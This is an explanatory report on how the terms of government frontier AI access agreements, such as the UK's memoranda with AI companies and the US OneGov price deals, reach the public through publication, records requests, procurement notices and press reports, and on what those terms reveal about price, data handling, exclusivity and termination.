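# Public disclosure of terms in government frontier AI access agreements

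## What these agreements are and how their terms become public

A government frontier AI access agreement gives a government use of a company's most capable AI models. The suppliers are mostly American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The model usually runs on servers that the company or a cloud provider operates, and officials send it text and get text back without receiving a copy of the model. Because of this, the supplier can still raise the price, swap one model for another, read what officials send or cut off access after signing, unless the written terms prevent it. Governments signed many such agreements between 2024 and 2026, but the public has seen the wording of only some of them.

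The agreements take three forms. Under a purchase contract, the government pays for access to a company's models or for tools the company builds on them. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military tools, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intent and usually has no legal force. The UK government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 about using AI in public services. A pre-release testing agreement lets a government body examine a model before the public gets it. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

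Access agreements also matter to people who design AI treaties. A state that gave up developing frontier AI would presumably want something in return, most obviously a guarantee that it could keep using models built elsewhere. These agreements are the closest existing precedents for such a guarantee. Without a frontier system of its own to fall back on, the state would care a great deal about what access costs, who sees its data, whether anyone else gets priority, and who can switch the service off.

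### The four terms

Those concerns correspond to four contract terms: price, data handling, exclusivity and termination.

A complete price clause includes a unit price, such as dollars per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to meter usage) or dollars per official per month, and the rules for changing that price at renewal or when a newer model replaces the old one. A headline total is much less informative. The Pentagon's $200 million is a ceiling on spending, and nobody can work out from it what a given amount of use costs or whether a second government would get the same rate.

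A complete data-handling clause specifies where the company stores the government's prompts, files and outputs, and for how long. It also specifies who may read them, including company staff who screen for misuse, and whether the company may train future models on them.

An exclusivity clause may commit a government to buy from only one company, or commit a company not to serve that government's rivals. Softer versions include priority when computing capacity is short. Exclusivity is the hardest of the four to establish from partial evidence, because many agreements may have no such clause, and only someone with the complete text, including annexes, can confirm that.

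Termination terms cover who may end or suspend access, on what grounds and with how much notice. Suspension matters as much as termination because a ministry that has built its casework around a model is stuck immediately in either case. For foreign customers, the supplier state, meaning the state whose law governs the AI company, can also restrict the company's exports, and the contract does not bind that state. A complete clause would at least settle what the company owes the customer if the state restricts exports.

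### Routes to disclosure

The simplest way for the terms to become public is for a signatory to publish the agreement. Many governments also post procurement notices when they award contracts, but these typically give the buyer, supplier, value and dates, and seldom any clauses.

Companies also make public statements about their agreements when they choose. OpenAI reportedly finalized a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, and the next day it published a post saying the agreement had clauses against domestic surveillance. The Intercept later obtained an amended contract document dated February 27, in which the government had blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight". The public can therefore read OpenAI's description of the limits but not the terms for overseeing the system.

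Journalists got that document through a lawsuit that followed a freedom-of-information request. The suit, which The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The government removed descriptions of new items the Pentagon had added to its purchase, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The remaining route is leaks, which tend to reach the public through reporters who describe a document without printing it, so readers have to rely on the reporter's interpretation.

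Even an official release can leave doubt about what the parties agreed. In a second article the same day, The Intercept (2026) described a released document in which the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected this language and that the final agreement omits it. But the request was only for final, executed contracts, meaning those signed by both parties, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. Outsiders cannot confirm whether the final agreement omits the language without seeing the executed version.

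### Information requests in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Its staff search for the records, black out whatever they judge exempt, and release the rest. Before releasing a company's business information, they ordinarily ask the company for its views.

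FOIA has nine exemptions, which are legal grounds for withholding information, and four of them matter most for AI agreements. Exemption 1 covers classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that must be kept secret under another statute. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so disputes over disclosing prices naturally fall under it. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legally privileged material.

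If an agency refuses a request for records, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court, the agency has to justify withholding the records, commonly with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. In 2015, a federal court in Washington ordered the Treasury to revise its index because the judge could not tell from it whether the information came from outside the government.

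That question decides some Exemption 4 cases because the exemption covers commercial information only if the government obtained it "from a person", which includes companies, and it is privileged or confidential. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* traces how the meaning of "confidential" has changed. Under a 1974 appeals ruling, to withhold information an agency generally had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

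The change favours companies, which can supply much of the necessary evidence themselves by routinely marking documents as restricted, using confidentiality agreements and limiting who sees a file. Agencies must still show separately that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, though courts differ on what harm they have to demonstrate.

The total price of a government contract is rarely exempt from disclosure, but a contractor's line-item prices often can be, according to a summary of the case law in Inside Government Contracts (2018). It adds that there is no automatic rule and that contractors must make the argument case by case. The later Argus Leader decision, if anything, strengthened the contractor's position. A requester can therefore expect to get the total price, which is the least useful figure for comparing deals, but may well be denied the unit price.

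The law is less settled on clauses that the two sides negotiated. In 2016, a federal court in New York held that the terms of immigration detention contracts did not come "from a person" because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. A federal court in Washington, D.C., had ruled the opposite in 2002 about a royalty rate, reasoning that the licensee first supplied the figure, regardless of any later negotiation. Under the New York court's reasoning, an agency would struggle to withhold a termination or exclusivity clause as commercial information, but it could still try Exemption 1, which applies to properly classified text no matter who drafted it.

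### The American backlog

All of this depends on agencies processing the request. Agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports a backlog of 339,671 requests that had passed the legal time limit, up 27% in a year. Even requests that agencies classified as "simple" took 49 days on average. Meanwhile, the full-time FOIA workforce shrank from about 5,630 to 4,820. Staff fell by 16% at 25 large agencies, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes.

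Where agencies got as far as applying exemptions, they released everything in 18.9% of cases, something in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. These rates are a poor guide to AI contracts because the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, and two privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions that agencies cited. Exemption 4 accounted for only 0.68% and Exemption 1 for 0.21%. Partial releases also vary widely in how much they disclose. According to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000 for research, would not explain the purpose of the research, and responded to a records request with pages that were completely blacked out.

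The Pentagon's FOIA problems worsened faster than those of the government as a whole. Its 35 FOIA offices lost or turned over 37% of their staff, according to the *Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report to the Department of Justice* (2026) from the Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses. The backlog grew from 21,436 requests to 30,476. The department calls this a 27% increase, but its figures show an increase of about 42%. Its offices also replied about 867 times that they could neither confirm nor deny having the records, mostly citing classification or another secrecy statute. People who appealed a Pentagon decision waited an average of 195 days for an answer.

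Adam Marshall, who has litigated records requests for news organizations for over a decade, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a deadline shorter than a book's. So when the text of an AI contract hasn't surfaced, an agency may have refused to release it, a request may still be in the queue, or nobody may have thought it worth asking.

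### Information requests in the United Kingdom

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives authorities 20 working days to respond, which they can extend while they weigh the public interest. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then go to a tribunal. Central government may refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours' work, and other bodies may refuse one that would take more than 18 (Miller, 2026, *Freedom of Information in the news*). A request for one named contract should fall within these limits, but a request for all correspondence about an AI deal might easily exceed them. Central government bodies refused 2,196 requests on cost grounds in the first quarter of 2026.

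The Act treats commercial information differently from American law, in a way that should help requesters. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, requires the authority to show a causal link between the particular information and the harm. "Would" means the harm is more likely than not, while "would be likely to" can
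 cover a lower probability as long as the risk is real and significant. The authority must then ask whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm, a step that Exemption 4 lacks. Other exemptions cover national security and information received in confidence, and anything that comes from or relates to the security services is exempt outright.

Tribunals have applied the harm test fairly strictly. Derry City Council withheld its agreement with the airline Ryanair, arguing that release would hurt both of them, but it hadn't asked Ryanair. The tribunal refused to guess at the airline's concerns and disregarded the argument. Cranfield University tried to protect the pricing of a teaching contract with the Ministry of Defence. It lost because the ministry was unlikely to put the contract out to tender again, so there was no competition that disclosure could harm. An AI company competing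 with three rivals for the renewal of its contract would have a much better case than Cranfield.

Authorities must also review a contract clause by clause, and they cannot sign away their duties under the Act. A confidentiality clause is some evidence that a supplier fears harm from disclosure, but it does not protect information that is not in fact sensitive. The Commissioner applied this reasoning to a contract variation in *London Borough of Hillingdon v The Information Commissioner*, a 2026 case published by The National Archives. He found that the council had not considered each clause, and that the text set out what each side expected of the other without revealing any pricing structure or business practice. Many termination clauses would seem to fit that description.

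Britain also processes freedom of information requests better. The UK government's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) show that central bodies answered 89% of requests on time between January and March 2026. Of the requests they could resolve, they granted 37% in full and withheld 32% in full. But requests to government departments rose 21% in 2025 to 46,545, and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks people's use of AI is probably one cause.

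### Disclosure grades

Since a term can reach the public whole, in fragments or at second hand, it helps to grade how the public knows it.

| Disclosure grade | What the public has |
|---|---|
| Full text published | The wording that both parties signed |
| Official summary | A description by a signatory, either the government or the company |
| Released with redactions | Part of the wording, from an information request or a lawsuit |
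| Press report only | A journalist's account of something neither signatory has released |
| Not public | No usable information |

Each term gets its own grade, so one agreement can have four different grades. If the government releases a contract but blacks out the entire price clause, and nothing else reveals the price, then price is "not public" even if the rest of the contract is legible. The order of the table is only loosely an order of reliability, because an official summary is one party's version, while a redacted page still shows some of the document's own words. If a government publishes a complete agreement that has no clause on a term such as exclusivity, the grade for that term is still "full text published", because the public can see that the parties wrote nothing about it.

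## The United Kingdom's memoranda with AI companies

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding on behalf of the British government with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells language models to businesses. The government put the complete text of each on its website, so all four memoranda get the highest disclosure grade, "full text published". But they contain very little about price, data handling, exclusivity or termination.

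### The four texts

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on February 13, 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. Anthropic also continues its research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. The memorandum's only wording on data handling commits the government to "privacy preservation" as one of several core principles, and it does not cover storage, retention or training.

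The Cohere memorandum followed in June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly lists things the parties could do together, such as piloting tools across departments and exchanging good practice in defence. Its one fairly firm promise of access is that Cohere will give researchers on the government's fellowship programmes its latest models, along with expert support. It does not specify how many researchers will get access, how much they can use the models or who pays.

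DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on July 21, is broader in scope. It lists justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas for joint work, and says OpenAI could take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has picked for new data centres. Most of these plans are worded with "may". The closing clause makes the memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and says it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". It therefore doesn't change any existing or future contract, and the department can later buy from OpenAI or a competitor. The Anthropic memorandum ends with the same clause, and Cohere's with nearly the same one.

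Only the December text has anything like a set of general terms. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is also voluntary and non-binding, but it runs for 36 months from the last signature, a date the published version omits. It creates no financial commitments, and taking part will not affect Google DeepMind's chances in later competitions for government work. Any data the parties share must comply with privacy law, and they may not share personal data without a separate data sharing agreement. These provisions apply to data shared under the memorandum, so a department that later bought Google's Gemini models would need its own terms for what officials type into them.

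Google DeepMind also promises British scientists "priority access" to its AI tools for science, including AlphaGenome and AI co-scientist, and promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The AISI arrangement somewhat resembles the American testing agreements. The text does not define priority, so a British laboratory that received a tool weeks after an American one would have no clause to cite.

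| Memorandum | Price | Data handling | Exclusivity | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Silent | Privacy as a guiding principle | Silent, with later procurement open | Silent |
| Cohere, June 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent, with later procurement open | Silent |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent, with later procurement open | Silent |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | No financial commitments | Privacy law applies; personal data needs a separate agreement | No exclusive commitment; undefined "priority access" for British scientists and AISI | 36-month term, nothing on ending early |

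The memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, which would contain any price, notice period or exclusive commitment, so it is hard to tell what the memoranda's omissions mean. A government can therefore publish a non-binding document in full without disclosing any terms. Publication is also easy for both sides to accept, since such a document contains little that a company would want to keep secret.

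Kirkwood (2025), in *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*, argues that the government has no obligation to publish further details of the OpenAI memorandum, because the memorandum is neither binding nor a paid consultancy. People can still file information requests, but they have to know what to ask for. The four parallel memoranda at least suggest that the department has not tied itself to one supplier.

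### The Google Cloud partnership

Google's cloud business had reached a separate arrangement with the government in July 2025. DSIT announced it in a press release, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, without attaching the agreement, and does not appear to have published the text since. According to the release, Google Cloud would help public bodies replace outdated systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030, while Google DeepMind would lend technical expertise. In a note to editors, the department adds that the arrangements would comply with procurement law and "may be subject to future commercial agreements".

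The Stack, a technology news site, emailed the government several times to ask what the partnership was. A spokesperson replied that it defined how the two sides would work together, included no specific commercial agreement and "sits outside of the Procurement Act". Any contract that followed would comply with the Act. By this account, the government held no tender because it was not buying anything. The training would cost taxpayers nothing, and civil servants could choose whether to use it. Google had so far committed only to tailoring material on its existing free online platform.

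The spokesperson said that Google's status as a strategic partner gave it "a visible position in the public sector market". That could be quite valuable to Google, which had won £1 million of work under one government cloud framework, compared with £365 million for Amazon Web Services. As The Stack recounts, The Guardian compared Google with Palantir, a US data-analysis company that began working for the government in 2020 for £1 and won a £330 million health data contract in 2023. Palantir won the second contract in a competition, so the comparison doesn't show that working almost for free guarantees later income, but it does suggest why a company might offer to do so. The December memorandum addresses the worry that such work could lead to paid contracts with its clause on later competitions. Outsiders can't check whether the July arrangement has an equivalent clause.

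### Criticism, trials and deliverables

The OpenAI memorandum drew criticism within days. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. She wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use for training, and wanted assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under UK data protection law. Martha Dark, executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, said the government's data would be enormously valuable to OpenAI for training the next version of ChatGPT.

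A spokesperson for Kyle's department said that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets", that the department always complies with data protection law and that any later procurement would follow the usual processes. The published text supports the first point, since nothing in it grants access to data. But Onwurah was also asking what would come next, and the department responded to that only by citing its usual procedures. The memorandum does not include the assurance about datasets, so the public has only the department's statement.

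Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native", later used an information request to find out what the memorandum had produced. More than seven months after the signing, the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, said Britain had plenty of ambition and spending but a problem with delivery. His firm presumably gains when organizations adopt AI faster, but the information about the lack of trials came from the department.

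In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, did not say yes or no. He referred the questioner to the published memoranda, which contain no such deliverables, and gave examples of work in progress, such as Anthropic's assistant for the government website GOV.UK and OpenAI's collaboration with the Ministry of Justice. He added that work with AISI had led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models. This is the most concrete result he listed, but it is hard to attribute to the memoranda because both companies were already working with AISI when they signed them.

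Narayan's answer and the reply to Valliance are compatible, because the Ministry of Justice is a different department and bought ChatGPT separately. However, the memorandum contains no test for whether a project happened "under" it, so the government can count a project as a result of the partnership in one setting and leave it out in another.

### The GOV.UK assistant

Anthropic's assistant is the clearest case of a memorandum leading to a product, and DSIT did hold a competition for it. The department's March 2025 notice, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies to support agentic AI powered* (2025), invited companies that were building AI agents on their own language models. DSIT told consultancies, integrators and licence sellers that the early stage was not relevant to them unless they had a partner. It planned a pilot in 2025/26 and a national service in 2026/27, and would decide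 at each stage whether to continue. The estimated value was £0.

The tender followed in August. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) again gives a value of £0, with contract dates from October 1, 2025 to October 1, 2026 and a possible extension to April 2027. Bidders had to consult a separate tender pack for the award criteria. The trade association techUK explained the £0 value in its *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), which describes a 12-month pro bono pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment", likely to be followed by paid contracts for supporting work.

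The pilot is publicly recorded as free, but the price of the national service has not been published and may not have been set yet. If the government wanted to continue after the pilot, it would have to negotiate with a company whose model already ran the assistant. Its position would be weak unless it had fixed the later price in advance or could switch models cheaply. The tender pack or the signed agreement might address this, but the notices do not.

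DSIT announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Anthropic, and most other known details come from the company. Anthropic wrote that its engineers would work alongside the Government Digital Service (GDS), the DSIT unit that runs GOV.UK, so that the government could maintain the system independently. Users would control what the assistant remembered about them and could opt out at any time. The government could then part with Anthropic's engineers more easily, but the assistant would still depend on Claude, the company's model. By March 2026 DSIT had listed only the two notices for this procurement and no award notice. That month Ian Murray, the digital government minister, said the pilot would end soon and an evaluation would follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

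The data terms are much clearer for GOV.UK Chat, a separate chatbot that answers questions from government web pages. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) notes that it originally ran on OpenAI's technology and now runs on Claude. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of how the tool works, identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4, running in the government's own Amazon cloud account. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and authorized members of the GOV.UK AI team can read them. No outside company received access to data for developing the tool. But these details describe the department's practice and may not match what Anthropic or Amazon promised in writing.

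The same record lists the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", with no explanation or price. Because the model runs through Amazon, Amazon may well bill the government for some of the cost, and a search for Anthropic's name would miss those charges. The evidence on exclusivity is better. In Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that GDS had considered models from several suppliers and had tested OpenAI's before Anthropic's. Whatever the earlier arrangement with OpenAI was, it did not stop GDS from switching.

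### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced that 2,500 civil servants would get ChatGPT. Contracts Finder (2025), a government database of contract notices, lists the purchase as a "Foundational AI Tool Licence" worth £6,753,400. The licence runs from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2027, and the supplier is CDW, a technology reseller. The notice does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, and it does not give the number of licences, the data terms or the exit terms.

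City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* linked the figure to the ChatGPT deal and noted that the ministry had not disclosed the full commercial terms. If the entire sum bought ChatGPT for 2,500 people, it would come to about £113 per person per month. That estimate is uncertain because the total may be a ceiling, since the notice also gives the contract's value as a range from £1 to £6,753,400, and because it could include support, more users or other products.

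The ministry did announce one data term, which was that it would use OpenAI's new option to store customer data on British servers. Kirkwood objects that storing data in the UK is not the same as controlling it, because a US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data they hold abroad. This leaves part of Onwurah's concern unanswered.

The form of the Ministry of Justice's deal with OpenAI is uncertain. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* describes a memorandum of understanding between the two, which would be a fifth memorandum, separate from DSIT's four. It does not appear to be public.

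### Coding assistants and model APIs

GDS has also bought AI coding assistants for software engineers across the public sector. According to Contracts Finder (2026), it paid the reseller Softcat £700,000 for licences lasting from January 7 to July 7, 2026. The notice describes "a comprehensive range" of assistants without naming any or giving the number of licences. *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (Government Digital Service, 2025) names the products used in an earlier three-month trial, which began in July 2024, as GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. GDS may have bought these again, but it wrote that other tools had since met its requirements too.

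Another notice on Contracts Finder records a five-month contract to integrate coding assistants across several organizations, measure their effect and encourage their use. It is worth £3,333,333, nearly five times the price of the licences, so comparing countries by licence fees alone would miss most of this spending.

DSIT's purchase of API access, which lets its software send requests directly to AI models, is smaller and in one way more opaque. According to DSIT's notice *API Access OpenRouter* (2025), for the year from November 2025 the department pays £104,000 before tax to OpenRouter, a New York company that offers many developers' models through a single connection. DSIT bought the access without competition, which the rules allow for a contract of that size. The notice gives the price after tax as £130,000, although the standard 20% rate would make it £124,800. It does not list the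 models, so outsiders can't tell which companies receive the department's prompts or what those companies may do with them.

### Contracts behind the notices

Some British notices on Contracts Finder include a contract. GDS attached a redacted agreement to its notice for £450,000 of online training licences from Softcat, although the database labels the file a "Contract draft". The housing ministry attached a redacted copy of the signed contract to its notice for £4.5 million of technical services for AI pilots. The Ministry of Justice's notice for its larger AI licence purchase lists no attachment. Publishing a redacted contract is therefore practical, even for AI work, but departments do it inconsistently.

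A sales listing on the government's Digital Marketplace discloses more about some of the four terms than the notices for signed deals do. In *Anthropic (Claude)*, the reseller Generation Digital offers public bodies discounts that rise from nothing on contracts below £250,000 a year to 20% on those above £5 million. The listing also states that buyers cannot choose where their data is stored or processed, and that they must export anything they need before the service ends because Anthropic keeps no prompts or outputs after an account closes. These are the reseller's standard terms, and a large department could negotiate different ones. The discounts are also of limited use without the starting price.

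Notices are also a poor basis for measuring the whole market. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counted more than 280 AI deals, together worth over £500 million, that public bodies had signed without any competition since Labour took office in 2024. The campaign group used data from the procurement firm Sell to State and found that 60% of the contracts did not legally require a tender. The largest was a civil service training contract with KPMG and Ernst & Young, so the total includes much more than access to frontier models. It also misses deals whose descriptions lacked the firm's search terms, such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", and the firm excluded purchases under long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. The Ministry of Justice licence and the coding assistants appear to be among those excluded purchases.

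## US civilian agencies and the OneGov price agreements

For US civilian agencies, price is the easiest of the four terms to find. Through its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, negotiates with software companies on behalf of all agencies and then announces the prices. GSA has announced OneGov agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not appear to have published the text of either.

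To get a OneGov price, an agency places an order under the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products that suppliers have agreed to sell at set rates. A OneGov deal for AI is in effect a special offer in that catalogue. According to GSA, sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule on August 5, 2025, and announced the first AI offer, for ChatGPT, the next day.

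The headline price more or less has to be public, because officials across the government can place orders and need to know what they can order and at what price. When it announced a deal with the software firm CORAS, GSA noted that it posts product details and ordering guidance for all its limited-time OneGov offers. Publicity also suits both sides, since GSA can point to savings and the company can advertise to millions of federal employees. None of this gives anyone a reason to publish the rest of the contract.

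### The $1 offers

Under the first offer, as GSA announced it, each participating agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, plus 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. A purchase guide from Carahsoft, a reseller that handles many technology sales to the government, gives more precise terms. Any federal body could buy, and access ended on September 30, 2026 whatever the start date, so an agency that joined in July 2026 paid the same $1 for three months. "Unlimited" meant 100 million units of credit for the advanced models. More credit and support packages cost extra, but the guide lists no prices for them and tells buyers to ask for a quote.

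GSA announced the Claude offer later in August 2025, also at $1 per agency for up to a year. The offer covered all three branches of government, and GSA promised access to Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates". *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the guide to the offer from the reseller Carahsoft, repeats the promise but limits buyers to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". This excludes Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time. GSA's announcement does not mention the restriction.

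Carahsoft's guide also limits the executive-branch offer to civilian agencies, which excludes the Pentagon. GSA told Congress and the courts to buy through their own contracts "at the terms contained within this agreement", but it did not attach the agreement.

The discount was very large on paper. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously been listed on the schedule at $191 per user per year. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. Under the offer, either agency would have paid $1.

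Agencies may not have saved that much, because many would not have bought a licence for everyone at $191. GSA (2026) credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings across roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 each, but does not explain the calculation. If it multiplied ordinary prices by the number of people with access, the total includes many licences that agencies would not have bought. OpenAI's $1 price is obviously promotional, so nobody can infer from it what the company would charge a government with no alternative supplier.

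### What happened when the offers expired

The AI companies replaced or extended their offers, in some cases with very little notice.

| Offer | Price | Eligible buyers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Federal bodies | August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026 |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Federal civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | August 2025 to August 10, 2026, later extended to October 31, 2026 |
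| ChatGPT models, second agreement | 50% off usage | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
| Claude models, second agreement | 40% off usage | Federal agencies | Announced October 27, 2026 |

OpenAI's successor deal came 20 days before its old one expired. Will (2026) noted in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that two other AI offers were due to expire at the end of the same month. Anthropic's was one of them, so its end date had already been moved from August 10. A website update then moved it to October 31, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. GSA announced the replacement for Anthropic's deal four days before that deadline.

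Google had been charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini. It extended the offer from September to November 15, and then extended it again. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the second extension three days after the offer had lapsed. Agencies that relied on Claude had four days' notice of the new price, while ChatGPT users had nearly three weeks.

The reporting on the Claude extension also shows why a press report gets a lower disclosure grade than an official summary. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Will and Robles, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user. GSA had announced $1 per agency, and Carahsoft, which sold the product, priced it "per organization". An agency with 1,000 users would pay $1,000 at the per-user price and $1 at the per-agency price. The reporters may have made a mistake, but without the text of the extension, outsiders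 cannot rule out that it changed the unit.

### Why a percentage discount does not fix a price

The new deals charge by usage. According to GSA, governments get 50% off the tokens they use across ChatGPT models, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. They can buy from OpenAI directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. MeriTalk adds that OpenAI waived its standard fee of $15 per user per month. For 1,000 users, that fee would have been $180,000 a year, close to what they would have paid at the old schedule price. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's deal has the same structure with a 40% discount, but gave no end date for it.

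The OpenAI arrangement, which GSA calls "stable, discounted pricing", fixes the percentage discount but not the price. Suppose an agency uses a billion tokens a year at an invented list price of $10 per million. With the 50% discount, it pays $5,000 instead of $10,000. If OpenAI then doubles its list price, the agency still gets 50% off but pays $10,000 for the same usage, which is what it would originally have paid without a discount.

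A buyer with a discount *d* on a list price *L* pays (1 − *d*) × *L*, so multiplying the list price by 1/(1 − *d*) cancels the discount. A two-thirds rise in the list price would cancel Anthropic's 40% discount.

GSA's announcement mentions no cap on the list price and no date on which it is frozen, though the schedule contract may well limit increases. Competition also restrains increases, since a company that doubled its list price would lose some of its private customers. If list prices fall, the government gets half off the lower price. But a government that needed a guaranteed price would want it in the contract rather than relying on the market.

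The bill can also rise even if the list price doesn't change, whereas under the $1 offer the agency knew its basic bill in advance. A newer model may cost more per token or use more tokens on the same task. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which warns that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens, making costs hard to predict. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, points out that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the spending.

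### Data, exclusivity and termination

The reseller's guides, which are sales leaflets, are the best public evidence for the other three terms of the $1 offers. The OpenAI guide promises that data will stay in the United States. It does not cover training, retention or who at the company may read what officials type. The Anthropic guide lists "not used for training" among the features of Claude for Enterprise. It makes no such promise for Claude for Government, the version approved for sensitive unclassified data, although Anthropic may well have made one elsewhere.

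The Claude offer was available "exclusively" on Carahsoft's schedule contract. Buyers had to use that reseller for the offer, but they could still use other companies' models. GSA had deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, so it had not promised any of them the whole civilian market. The public evidence doesn't rule out weaker commitments, such as priority for federal users when computing capacity is short.

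Neither guide covers ending an agreement early. OpenAI's subscription did not renew automatically. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, the web page for the Claude offer, repeats that both the offer and the access expire on the end date.

Several missing documents would fill these gaps, including the agreement between GSA and each company and the licence terms attached to the schedule contract. Schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard commercial licence, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The companies' standard terms are online, but an outsider can't tell which version GSA accepted or which terms it negotiated away. An individual agency's order could change the terms again.

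### Anthropic's five weeks off the schedule

The government ended its OneGov agreement with Anthropic early. On February 27, 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, a free platform where agencies test AI models. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's acquisition service, posted that GSA had also terminated the OneGov deal, ending the company's availability in all three branches, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026).

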